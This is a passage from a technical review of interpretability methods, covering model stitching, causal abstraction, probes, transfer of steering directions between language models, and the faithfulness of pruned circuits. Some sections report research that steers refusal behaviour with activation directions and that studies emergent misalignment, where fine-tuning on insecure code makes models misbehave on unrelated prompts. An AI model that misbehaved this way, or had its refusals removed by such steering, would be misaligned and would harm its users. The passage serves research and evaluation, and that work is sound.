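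The map has connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to one that steers the output, although the two are unrelated in the model's own computation. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to their spread. It also gives stricter conditions under which a rotation can do the same.

This happens in real models too. On the gender task, rotations had some effect in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, but not consistently. A slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by an arbitrary linear map on just two coordinates, had a strong effect across layers.

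A more worrying case is two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where a variable for carrying the one is a sensible hypothesis. The same slightly freer map found a "carry" variable, and swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The model can apparently add without this "carry" variable, though the test isn't conclusive because models can sometimes compensate for a deletion. These maps had passed on held-out examples, so neither requiring linearity nor using a random test split would have caught the problem.

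Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map aligns with it, because the map gives control over the network's output. But they deny that all such alignments are explanatory.

They illustrate this with a circuit for the equality task that has two intermediate values. $D_1$ records whether $x_1 = x_2$, and $D_2$ records the final answer, which it computes in one step from all four inputs. The circuit never computes whether $x_3 = x_4$, but a map can recover this value, $B_2$, by checking whether $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, so the two-equality algorithm fits. However, setting $B_1$ without disturbing $B_2$ requires overwriting $D_1$ and also replacing the rule for $D_2$, which is closer to rebuilding the circuit than to changing a value in it.

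Geiger and colleagues count an alignment as an explanation when it predicts what a system will do on untested inputs. If a child really compares two relations, for example, a child who succeeds with shapes and faces should also succeed with arrows. An alignment that relies on states foreign to the child's own processing gives no reason to expect this. They cite experiments in which linear alignments helped to predict whether a language model would cope with altered versions of a task. Their standard seems right for a surrogate, whose main purpose is to predict how the production model will behave in new situations. It also fits the experiment with unfamiliar names, in which the alignment to the trained model still held but the one to the untrained model did not.

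### The same argument about probes

Interpretability researchers had a very similar argument some years earlier about probes, which are small models trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. A simple probe may miss information the network has, while a powerful one may learn to compute the property itself. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed solutions, none of which settled the argument.

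One solution was the control task. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, train the same kind of probe to predict it, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. A probe that does equally well on both is probably memorising. Another solution was to measure description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a complicated probe lowers it only by saving more bits on the labels than its own description adds. A third was to plot accuracy against the probe's complexity and report the whole curve.

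All three have a counterpart in stitching. A researcher could create a control task by assigning each group of inputs an arbitrary answer and training the stitching layer to produce it. Smith and colleagues effectively did this when they shifted every label by one, and the stitch at later layers still passed. The description length of a map of rank $k$ between two layers of 4,096 neurons is roughly its number of free parameters, $k(8192 - k)$, which is 8,191 for rank 1 and about 131,000 for rank 16.

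### Several explanations of one network

Even with very simple maps, more than one algorithm can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was so small that they could search exhaustively for explanations instead of training a map.

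They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. On average, a circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

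Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because an algorithm found in two places is counted twice. These are also toy networks, and an explanation has to be correct on only a few inputs. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates.

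Méloux and colleagues ask whether non-uniqueness matters, since an explanation that predicts and controls a network may be useful even if it isn't the only one. For a surrogate, it matters whenever the competing explanations would disagree about a case that someone cares about. Passing the test shows that the surrogate is one of the models that fit, but another might behave differently on the next input. The result for several gates suggests that validating a surrogate on many behaviours with one shared map would partly remedy this, because fewer alternatives would fit.

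*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) shows that two models of the same data-generating process are related by a single map that preserves a suitable notion of distance, provided that the data have no symmetries. Its alignment method requires both models to have the same number of dimensions, but a wide, sparse surrogate usually has a different number from its production model.

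### What a linear stitch can fit

An ordinary stitching test is easier to pass than an interchange test, because the stitching layer needn't be invertible and the test never swaps activations between inputs. If the front model gives every input different activations, and the end model can produce every answer when given the right activations, an unrestricted map can make the stitched network give any answer to any input.

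For linear maps, the number of inputs sets the limit, which is the reason for the warning that Klabunde and colleagues relay. Let $H_A$ again be the table of the front model's activations, with $N$ inputs as rows and $D$ neurons as columns. Choose any answers for the $N$ inputs, find activations from which the end model gives them, and put these in a table $T$. The stitching layer needs a matrix $W$ with $H_A W = T$. If the rows of $H_A$ are linearly independent, which requires $D \ge N$, then $H_A H_A^{+}$ is the identity matrix, so

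$$W = H_A^{+} T \quad\text{gives}\quad H_A W = H_A H_A^{+} T = T.$$

The fit is perfect whatever $T$ contains. For example, suppose two inputs have the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1), and we want the map to return 5 and −3. The weights (5, −8) do this, since $1 \cdot 5 + 0 \cdot (-8) = 5$ and $1 \cdot 5 + 1 \cdot (-8) = -3$. Other weights would fit any other pair of numbers. With the weights (5, −8), a third input with activations (1, 2) would get −11, whether or not that was the right value, so testing the map on new inputs can show that it doesn't generalize.

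The problem fades gradually as the number of inputs, $N$, grows. If the activations have $r$ independent dimensions and the targets are pure noise, the best linear map reproduces, on average, a fraction $r/N$ of the noise's variance. With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, that is 41%, even though the noise has no relation to the front model. On new inputs from the same source, the fraction would be zero or negative.

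A flexible map is most likely to pass a test by itself when the test covers a single narrow behaviour. Suppose a researcher tests which quotation mark a model uses to close a string, using 500 prompts and the last-token activations from a layer with 1,024 independent dimensions. A linear stitch could then produce any pattern of single and double quotation marks on those prompts. Adding prompts from the same few templates helps less than adding the same number of varied prompts, because their activations are nearly the same.

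Gao and colleagues' bridges are linear apart from AbsTopK and far less flexible than a reversible network. But a count of the bridges' parameters leaves out the surrogate's own weights, which training also adjusts.

### Controls for a stitching result

An untrained network is the easiest control to run. Bansal and colleagues already used one as the front model, and the experiments on causal abstraction show why this control should be routine. Random weights preserve the input, so a flexible map has enough information to compute the answer itself. A surrogate should stitch much better than an untrained copy of itself when both use the same kind of map, the same data and the same amount of training. Replacing the end model's later layers with untrained ones is another useful control. If that hybrid also works, the production model contributed nothing to the pass.

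The more demanding comparison is with a wrong surrogate that is competent but solves the task by another method. Sutter and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment with two algorithms for one logical task involving three equalities, $P$, $Q$ and $R$. One algorithm computes "$P$ and $Q$" and "$Q$ and $R$", then checks whether either is true. The other computes $Q$ and "$P$ or $R$", then checks whether both are true. They trained one network to use each algorithm and tested both algorithms on both networks. With orthogonal maps, at the layer targeted in training, the right algorithm scored perfectly, while the wrong one scored about 0.75 in one network and 0.65 in the other. When the maps were reversible networks, the gap almost disappeared.

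A surrogate's score means little without its rivals' scores for comparison, because a wrong algorithm's score of 0.75 would look respectable if nobody had tested the right one. The technique that produced these networks could also produce the rivals. It fixes the alignment map in advance and trains the network's weights until swaps have the effects they should have under a chosen algorithm. A researcher could use it to build a surrogate that is as accurate and sparse as the real one but is known to use a different method.

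A random split is not enough, because the maps on untrained Pythia models and the false "carry" variable both passed tests that used one. Held-out inputs have to differ from the training inputs in kind, for example in their names, templates, topics or programming languages. Some linear maps do well on such tests. Gorbett and Jana's affine maps kept most of their accuracy on classification tasks even when fitted on unrelated text, such as Wikipedia articles and film reviews, which largely rules out the maps having learned those tasks.

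Finally, researchers should report accuracy for a range of maps, not just the best one. A reasonable series would run from rank 1 through higher ranks to an unrestricted linear map and then a small nonlinear network, with the number of training inputs stated each time. Nobody has found a principled point at which a map becomes too complex, and Sutter and colleagues see no way to derive one without assumptions about how networks encode information. Comparing whole curves of accuracy against map complexity partly avoids the problem. If the surrogate beats the controls (untrained networks and wrong surrogates) with every simple map, and the controls catch up only when the map becomes powerful, the early lead is evidence for the surrogate. If all the curves rise together, the accuracy comes from the map.

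## Carrying interventions from one model to another

A stitching test transfers a whole internal state from one model to another, so success does not show which part of the state mattered. In a more specific test, researchers find a single direction that changes one model's behaviour, send it through the learned map, add it to the other model's activations, and check whether that model's behaviour changes in the same way. Gao and colleagues did this on a small scale when they steered a dense model through their bridges. Larger studies have since added the comparisons that those tests lacked, but they pair ordinary language models with each other rather than a surrogate with a production model.

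### Directions and recovery

Researchers usually find a steering direction by comparing two contrasting groups of prompts, $A$ and $B$, such as harmful and harmless instructions. They subtract the source model's average activations on $B$ from its average on $A$ to get $\delta_S = \bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B$. To steer a model, they add a multiple of this difference to its activations while it runs. To transfer the direction to another model, they apply an affine map $x \mapsto xW + b$ to both averages and subtract again. The constant $b$ cancels, which leaves $\delta_S W$.

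The map usually comes from ridge regression, which is direct matching with a penalty $\lambda\|W\|_F^2$ on large weights. Ridge regression therefore doesn't train the map to produce the behaviour that the test measures, whereas training on the task loss might.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, score the result as recovery:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

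Here $E$ measures the behaviour, for example the share of requests that the target refuses. $E_0$ is its level without intervention, and $E_{\text{native}}$ is its level when the target is steered with a direction found in the target itself. If the target refuses 2% of harmless requests without intervention, 92% with its own direction and 47% with the carried one, recovery is $(47-2)/(92-2) = 50\%$. Random directions of the same length serve as the control and should give a recovery close to zero.

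### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

Armstrong and colleagues tested 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families. Every model can be a source or a target, which gives 110 ordered pairs. For each pair they fitted a ridge map between the models' residual streams at the last token of a prompt, after scaling the activations to length 1. They carried three tools through the maps:

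- A refusal direction, the average difference between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They added it at one layer of the target, usually halfway through, and counted how many of 64 new harmless requests the target refused.
- A correctness direction, built from 50 multiple-choice questions by subtracting the average activations for wrong answers from those for right ones. It selects the answer whose activations lie furthest along it. The tests were science questions (ARC) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).
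- A sentiment probe, built from 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, which classifies new reviews.

Only the refusal direction is an intervention, since the other two tools read activations without changing them. The table shows how the results depended on the text used to fit the map. "Task prompts" are unlabeled text of the kind the tool works on. The first three columns give recovery, and the last gives accuracy. The targets' own probes had an accuracy of 89.5%.

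| Map fitted on | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map: a random direction in the target | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

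(A negative recovery on ARC or TruthfulQA means that the tool chose worse than the target does when it simply picks the answer it finds most likely.)

Random directions had almost no effect on refusal, so the effect was specific to the mapped direction. Adding only 16 harmful and 16 harmless task prompts to the ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 102%, and 97% of 500 runs reached at least 80%. In one example, Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs related to programming while steering it with a direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered normally with the general map, but when the map included task prompts, it refused in the same words as when steered with its own direction.

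Model family and size made little difference to refusal once the map included task prompts. A direction from the 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter one, and a direction carried the other way recovered 96%. With the general map, recovery depended mostly on the target model, ranging from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B. The figures above 100% seem to result from scaling the activations and testing each target at a single strength. Over the full range of strengths, the map with task prompts recovered 95%.

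Carrying the refusal direction has little practical value, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, because the same 32 prompts are enough to build one directly in the target. The other tools are more useful. On ARC, the best direction they could find in the target without labels scored below zero, whereas the carried direction did about as well as one built from about 25 labelled questions.

### Coverage

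Why should the map's training text matter so much? Suppose that the two models really do correspond linearly, so that the target's activations are $y = xA + b$ plus unrelated noise. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the source's and the target's activations on the map's training prompts, with the averages subtracted. Ridge regression gives

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y.$$

Substituting $Y = XA + \text{noise}$ shows that $W$ is, on average, $SA$, where $S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$. The target's own direction is on average $\delta_S A$, while the carried one is $\delta_S S A$. The whole difference is due to $S$, which depends only on $\lambda$ and the source's activations. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define the coverage of a direction as

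$$c = \frac{\|\delta_S S\|}{\|\delta_S\|}.$$

If the training activations have total squared variation $s$ along an eigenvector of $X^\top X$, then $S$ multiplies the direction's component along that eigenvector by $s/(s+\lambda)$. This factor is close to 1 where the activations vary a lot and exactly 0 where they don't vary at all.

A few relevant prompts can make a carried direction much more accurate. Suppose the source has two neurons and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Let $A$ be the identity, so that the target's own direction is also (0.6, 0.8). If the training activations vary only along the first axis, and the penalty is negligible along that axis, $S$ turns the direction into (0.6, 0). Coverage is then 0.6, and the carried direction is 53 degrees from the target's own. Suppose we add a few prompts that vary along the second axis, just enough that $s = 3\lambda$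 there. The second entry now shrinks by a quarter instead of vanishing, and the result is (0.6, 0.6). Coverage rises to 0.85, and the error falls to 8 degrees.

Coverage does not fix the error by itself. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle $\theta$ between the two directions satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|A\|\,\|\delta_S\|}{\|\delta_S A\|}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ differs between pairs of models. If $A$ in the example scales the first axis by 0.1, the target's own direction becomes (0.06, 0.8) and the carried direction becomes (0.06, 0). The two are then 86 degrees apart, although the coverage is still 0.6.

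Average coverage of the refusal direction was 0.46 for the mathematics map, 0.88 for the general map and 0.995 with task prompts. Runs with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The ARC results show that training on text about the right topic is not enough. The general map's training text included 600 ARC questions without candidate answers, but the correctness direction is used on questions followed by a candidate answer.

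The rank correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and for both sets of questions, and 0.45 for sentiment. These figures mostly reflect differences between training texts. For refusal with the general map alone, the correlation across pairs was −0.05, so coverage doesn't predict which two models will match. A simpler measure, how well the map predicts the target's activations on the tool's own prompts, correlated with recovery about as strongly. The experiments therefore support the general point about training data more than the coverage score itself.

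### Why a carried direction is less than a shared mechanism

The recovery of 102% is less surprising than it looks. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every linear function of the source's activations. If one of those functions takes one value on all the harmful prompts and another on all the harmless ones, the errors must average zero within each group. Without a penalty, the map then sends the source's average difference between the groups exactly to the target's on the training prompts, regardless of how either model uses that difference. The ridge penalty makes this match approximate, and new prompts of the same kind should give nearly the same averages.

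So the source only has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, even if it doesn't use the distinction to refuse. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts, and its own direction made it refuse only 20% of harmless ones, so Armstrong and colleagues dropped it as a target. They kept it as a source, and with the map fitted on all the task prompts, no run from any source recovered less than 67%, so Mistral's direction was evidently effective in other models.

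The 54% recovery with the general map is better evidence of a correspondence, because that map was not fitted specifically to harmful prompts. Testing an untrained source model would also help, because the experiment's controls replace the direction but never the model it comes from.

The test can report full recovery even when the two models detect different features, as the colour and shape detectors show. When every circle is red and every square is blue, the colour model's average activations for red and blue differ by 2, and the identity map carries this difference over unchanged. Adding 2 to the shape model's activation for a square changes it from −1 to +1, so the model outputs "circle". The shape model's own direction is also 2, so recovery is 100%. If colour and shape vary independently in the map's training data, the best map is zero, and recovery is 0%.

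A successful test therefore shows that, on inputs like those used to fit the map, a difference in the source corresponds to a direction that controls the target's behaviour. If the direction also steers the source, the two models share a causal direction on those inputs. They may still not share a mechanism, because the test doesn't show how either model computes the direction. For example, one model might detect harmful requests from a few alarming words and the other from their likely consequences. If the harmful test prompts have both alarming words and harmful consequences, the direction could still transfer perfectly.

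### When random directions work as well

Syed (2026) got much less encouraging results in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters this way and counted how many responses to 115 prompts contained unwanted code or references to insecure coding. The direction was the fine-tuned model's average activation at the last layer minus the original model's.

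Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the count by between 21 and 51 responses. Random directions of the same length had almost no effect in three of the four models, while the result for Gemma depended on the random seed. Syed then used ridge maps to carry the directions from one model to another. This reduced the count in six of the 12 ordered pairs, by between 13 and 46 responses, but in all six a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction.

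Random directions had little effect when scaled to the length of the target model's own direction, but a large effect when scaled to the length of a direction carried over from another model. Presumably the carried directions were much longer, and a big enough push in any direction disrupts the unwanted code. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by applying every direction at the same strength in a given target model.

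Poor coverage in the data used to fit the maps may also have contributed. Syed fitted them on the same 115 prompts, using "aligned" activations, apparently those of the models before fine-tuning. These activations may hardly vary along the misalignment direction, which is the difference that fine-tuning makes. If so, the models could still share a misalignment direction. Either way, the experiment shows that a large change in behaviour is not evidence of one.

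### Does a better map steer better?

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, paired five teacher models with four smaller students. They took questions that the teacher answered correctly and the student did not. While the student answered, they mapped the teacher's activations into the student's activation space and mixed them with the student's own. This corrected between 14% and 50% of the student's errors on TruthfulQA, depending on the pair. The correction rate had almost no correlation (−0.071) with how well the map predicted the student's activations.

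This is weak evidence that the quality of the map doesn't matter. With 20 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4. The maps also differed little in quality, with each pair's best map explaining between 62% and 68% of the variance. Each pair's correction rate is the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths. The main experiments also didn't compare the effect on behaviour with that of a random direction, so some of the corrections may be due to disturbing an answer that was already wrong.

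The relationship is probably loose, though, because direct matching also rewards a map for reproducing activations that the end model doesn't use. Armstrong and colleagues instead tried an output-based measure that is in effect a small stitching test. They put the mapped activations into the target at the last token of ordinary prompts, ran the remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the target's normal predictions. For a given target, sources with lower divergence tended to give better refusal recovery with the general map (rank correlation −0.46). Choosing the source with the lowest divergence raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight. A stitching score therefore gives some indication of which interventions will carry over, but it can't replace testing them.

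*Thinking in Different Spaces* also found that maps fitted on TruthfulQA did far worse on mathematics problems than simply predicting the average activation. The paper concluded that the two kinds of reasoning occupy orthogonal parts of the activation space. A simpler explanation is probably that the maps failed to extrapolate beyond the data they were fitted on, and later work by Armstrong and colleagues supports this. They found that one map fitted on nine domains predicted activations about as well as nine specialised maps (47% of the variance, compared with 48%). When they left a domain out of the fitting data, the map failed badly on that domain.

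### Carrying probes and features

The correctness and sentiment results show that two models hold similar information, but not that either model acts on it. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied this gap in 16 language models. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the part of each model's activations that the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers on problems that every model solved, and 5.5% on those that most models solved.

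Usama and Chang conclude that models share information about correctness without using it to produce answers. The evidence is limited, because the models had only five solved problems in common, and deleting the basis of such a weak probe would not be expected to change much. They also didn't test an intervention from one model in another. But the distinction between sharing information and using it is important for surrogates, because a probe that works in both models doesn't establish that the same edit would have the same effect in both.

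Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, carried probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoder features between smaller and larger models of the same family. They trained a pair of affine maps on ordinary web text by direct matching, with an extra penalty to encourage each map to undo the other. Their steering vectors made a Gemma model answer English prompts in another European language. The carried vectors worked on average, but for some languages they did about as well as the target's own vector, and for the others they did almost nothing. More common languages transferred better, as expected if the maps work best on languages well covered by their training text. The main comparison includes no random vectors, though a random vector seems unlikely to make a model switch to one particular language.

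Features related to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while those related to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues also followed a feature from GPT-2 small that in effect switches an attention head off by making it attend more to the first token. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred feature had this effect on one head but the opposite effect on another. A feature can thus keep its old role and gain a new one in the target model, so testing only for the expected effect may miss the new role.

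Some pairs of models may not match well enough to carry interventions between them. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected several models to one shared activation space and trained probes there for nine properties, such as toxicity and sentiment. The probes worked on a newly added model almost as well as on the original four. But before training, they had screened the candidate models with a ridge map, checking how often the mapped activations for a text were closest to the reference model's activations for the same text. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and those they rejected scored at most 5%. These results therefore apply only to models that had passed a compatibility test.

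### Swapping information in both directions

A carried direction changes the target by a fixed amount. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, instead swaps the current value of a variable from one model into another, which extends interchange interventions to two networks. The method learns a rotation $Q_i$ for each model $i$, so that the first few rotated coordinates hold the information that matters for the task. It then replaces those coordinates in model $i$ with the ones from model $j$:

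$$h_i' = Q_i^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_i h_i + D\,Q_j h_j\big],$$

where $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Grant trains and tests the swaps in both directions, and also within each model, then reports the accuracy of the worst direction. A mapping that works only one way therefore fails.

In one task, recurrent networks and small transformers both learned to read a series of symbols and then produce the same number of response symbols. Their internal states were fairly similar as measured by CKA, but swapping the count between them mostly failed. According to earlier work, this is because the recurrent networks carry a running count from step to step, whereas the transformers recompute it at each step from the earlier symbols. Overwriting a transformer's current state therefore does not change what it will compute at the next step.

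Grant also compared the method with ordinary stitching on pairs of recurrent networks. A rank-2 stitching map was nearly perfect, while the swaps needed about four dimensions. Stitching is easier because it replaces the end model's whole state, so the map needs only one workable state for each answer. It can also use parts of the front model's activations that don't affect the front model's own behaviour. A swap must work with the rest of the target's state, which it leaves in place.

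This makes the method attractive for surrogates, which often have a few channels that stand for known variables. But it has a disadvantage compared with a carried direction, because Grant trains the rotations on behaviour. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that alignment maps trained this way can link activity that a model ignores to a dormant direction, which affects the output but doesn't vary between ordinary inputs. Grant acknowledges that the method isn't guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity from the swapped coordinates.

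### States that the model never reaches

All these tests put the target model into states it might never reach on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common kinds of intervention moved activations away from their natural range. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it is a problem if it activates a normally inactive part of the network that then produces the expected behaviour.

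Their example has four inputs and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4).$$

The network outputs "class A" if the sum of the units is positive. Each class has two natural states, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
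|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B state plus the difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Steering succeeds in the last row, but only through $u_3$, which is never active on a natural input. Someone looking only at the output would wrongly conclude that the direction works through the network's usual route to class A. Such side effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same intervention gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others.

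As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment map with an added penalty on the distance between the altered activations and the average of natural activations that have the intended values of the variables. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In artificial data, the penalty also helped the map work on classes outside its training data. They stress that smaller deviations reduce the risk of activating hidden routes but don't eliminate it, so they also recommend repeating interventions in varied contexts.

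Carried directions are at particular risk of pushing a model into an unnatural state because steering often uses large vectors. In three of the ten refusal targets, Armstrong and colleagues added a vector 80% as long as a typical activation. Comparing the carried direction with the target's own doesn't remove the problem, since both may push the model into the same unnatural region. Weaker pushes are more informative. With vectors a tenth as long as a typical activation, the targets refused 10% of harmless requests with carried directions and 9% with their own, compared with 2% without steering. At two tenths, the figures were 28% and 27%. The close match at low strengths makes it less likely that the agreement depends on extreme states.

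## Whether the explanation is true of the surrogate itself

People interpret a sparse transformer by reading a small circuit extracted from it. That circuit explains the production model only if it accurately describes the surrogate and the surrogate matches the production model. Stitching tests only the second condition. If the circuit misdescribes the surrogate, even a perfect bridge between the two models won't make it a correct explanation of the production model.

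### How pruning finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues find the smallest circuit for a task by learning a mask over the model's nodes. Each node $i$ has a mask parameter $\tau_i$ between −1 and 1, and belongs to the circuit if $\tau_i$ is positive. Pruning mean-ablates every other node. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only the masks to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of nodes with } \tau_i > 0).$$

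An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the updates use the slope of a smooth curve instead. The procedure then keeps the fewest nodes that reach a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to about 86% probability on the right answer. It also rescales and shifts the pruned model's output scores, though Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is principled.

They argue that the resulting circuits are both sufficient and necessary. For sufficiency, they show that the circuit reaches the target loss with everything else ablated. But pruning optimises for this, so the result mainly shows that the search succeeded. For necessity, they ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance. This is better evidence, since the masks were not trained to produce that damage. But it shows only that the full model depends on these nodes,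 not that they do the same thing there as in the circuit.

Successful predictions about the unpruned model are more convincing. Besides the error on long lists, the bracket-counting circuit implied that an unmatched open bracket in a code comment would make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and it did. But Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits this closely, and chose them for their apparent simplicity.

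### Circuits that the full model does not use

In the February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori tested whether pruning can produce circuits that misrepresent the model. Drori pruned two-layer sparse models trained on simple stories. One task was to continue prompts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". About 10 nodes were enough for a loss below 0.05.

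Drori then made the task nonsensical by changing the right answer to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The nonsense task needed a larger circuit than the original, which is somewhat reassuring, but if pruning only uncovered existing mechanisms, it should not have found such an accurate circuit.

Choosing which nodes to keep is evidently a powerful form of training. There are more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, and gradient descent searches them for a combination that gives the desired answers. Drori cites earlier studies that found masks under which even image networks with random weights performed well.

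Circuits for sensible tasks also differed from the full model. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun for the first person named, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Another was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Drori compared the same parts before and after pruning:

| Part | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 node, first-name task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
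| Layer 1 attention output, first-name task | Shows the first person's gender at the last word | Does not depend on the first name at the last word |
| Layer 1 MLP output, punctuation task | Negative on questions, about zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions at the end of the sentence |
| Attention head, "he" or "she" task | Attends equally to every token | Attends mainly to the name |

The attention head still works in the pruned model because the only values it passes on are large for names and almost zero for other words, so it can attend to everything and still pass on only the name. Someone reading this circuit would miss how the full model finds the name, which is an important step.

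The most worrying result concerns new prompts. In the first-name task, Drori pruned only on prompts with two people of opposite genders. On these prompts, the rule "use the first person's gender" gives the same answers as the rule "use the opposite of the second person's gender". When both people have the same gender, the second rule is always wrong. The full model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts, so it must mostly have used the first rule.

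Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer on same-gender prompts, so they had apparently captured only the wrong rule. Others did much better, although the model and the pruning settings were the same. The colour and shape detectors raised the same problem, but here it occurs within a single model. The full model may also use the wrong rule to some extent, since its lower accuracy on same-gender prompts is consistent with using both rules and relying mainly on the right one.

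Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. It is also unclear how far the results apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori set the ablated nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but now thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter with similar experience had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits.

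Bridges do not protect against these failures. Drori trained the sparse models with bridges to a dense model, though none of the tests used the bridges. A bridge constrains the surrogate's weights and activations during training, but pruning happens afterwards and can combine the trained parts in new ways.

### Frozen normalisation

Pruning can go wrong because of the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the full model's stream has length 100, of which 5 units point towards the right answer. After rescaling to length 1, that part is 0.05. If a pruned model keeps only 2 of the 5 units, but its whole stream has length 10, the rescaled part is 0.2. The pruned model therefore favours the right answer more strongly, even though it has lost most of the evidence for it.

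To prevent this, Drori recorded the scaling factors while the full model processed each prompt and used them in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss. On same-gender prompts, the change improved the circuits from the wider of two models but made those from the narrower one worse. Drori had tuned the pruning settings separately for each case, so luck may explain some of the difference. Freezing the normalisation seems sensible, but it isn't enough to make circuits faithful.

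### Causal scrubbing

A stricter approach is to test the explanation's claims about each node. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed replacing activations in every way that should be harmless if the explanation is true. For example, suppose the explanation of the circuit for closing strings is that one channel carries only the type of the opening quotation mark. The test replaces that channel's activation with its value on another random string that opens with the same mark. Nodes that supposedly don't matter get their activations from any random string. The test makes all these replacements together, working back from the output to the input, and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

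Plausible explanations often do badly when tested. For a small model that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood Research's full explanation preserved 72% of performance. For attention heads that continue repeated sequences of text, the usual simple explanation preserved 35%, and a more complicated one preserved 86%.

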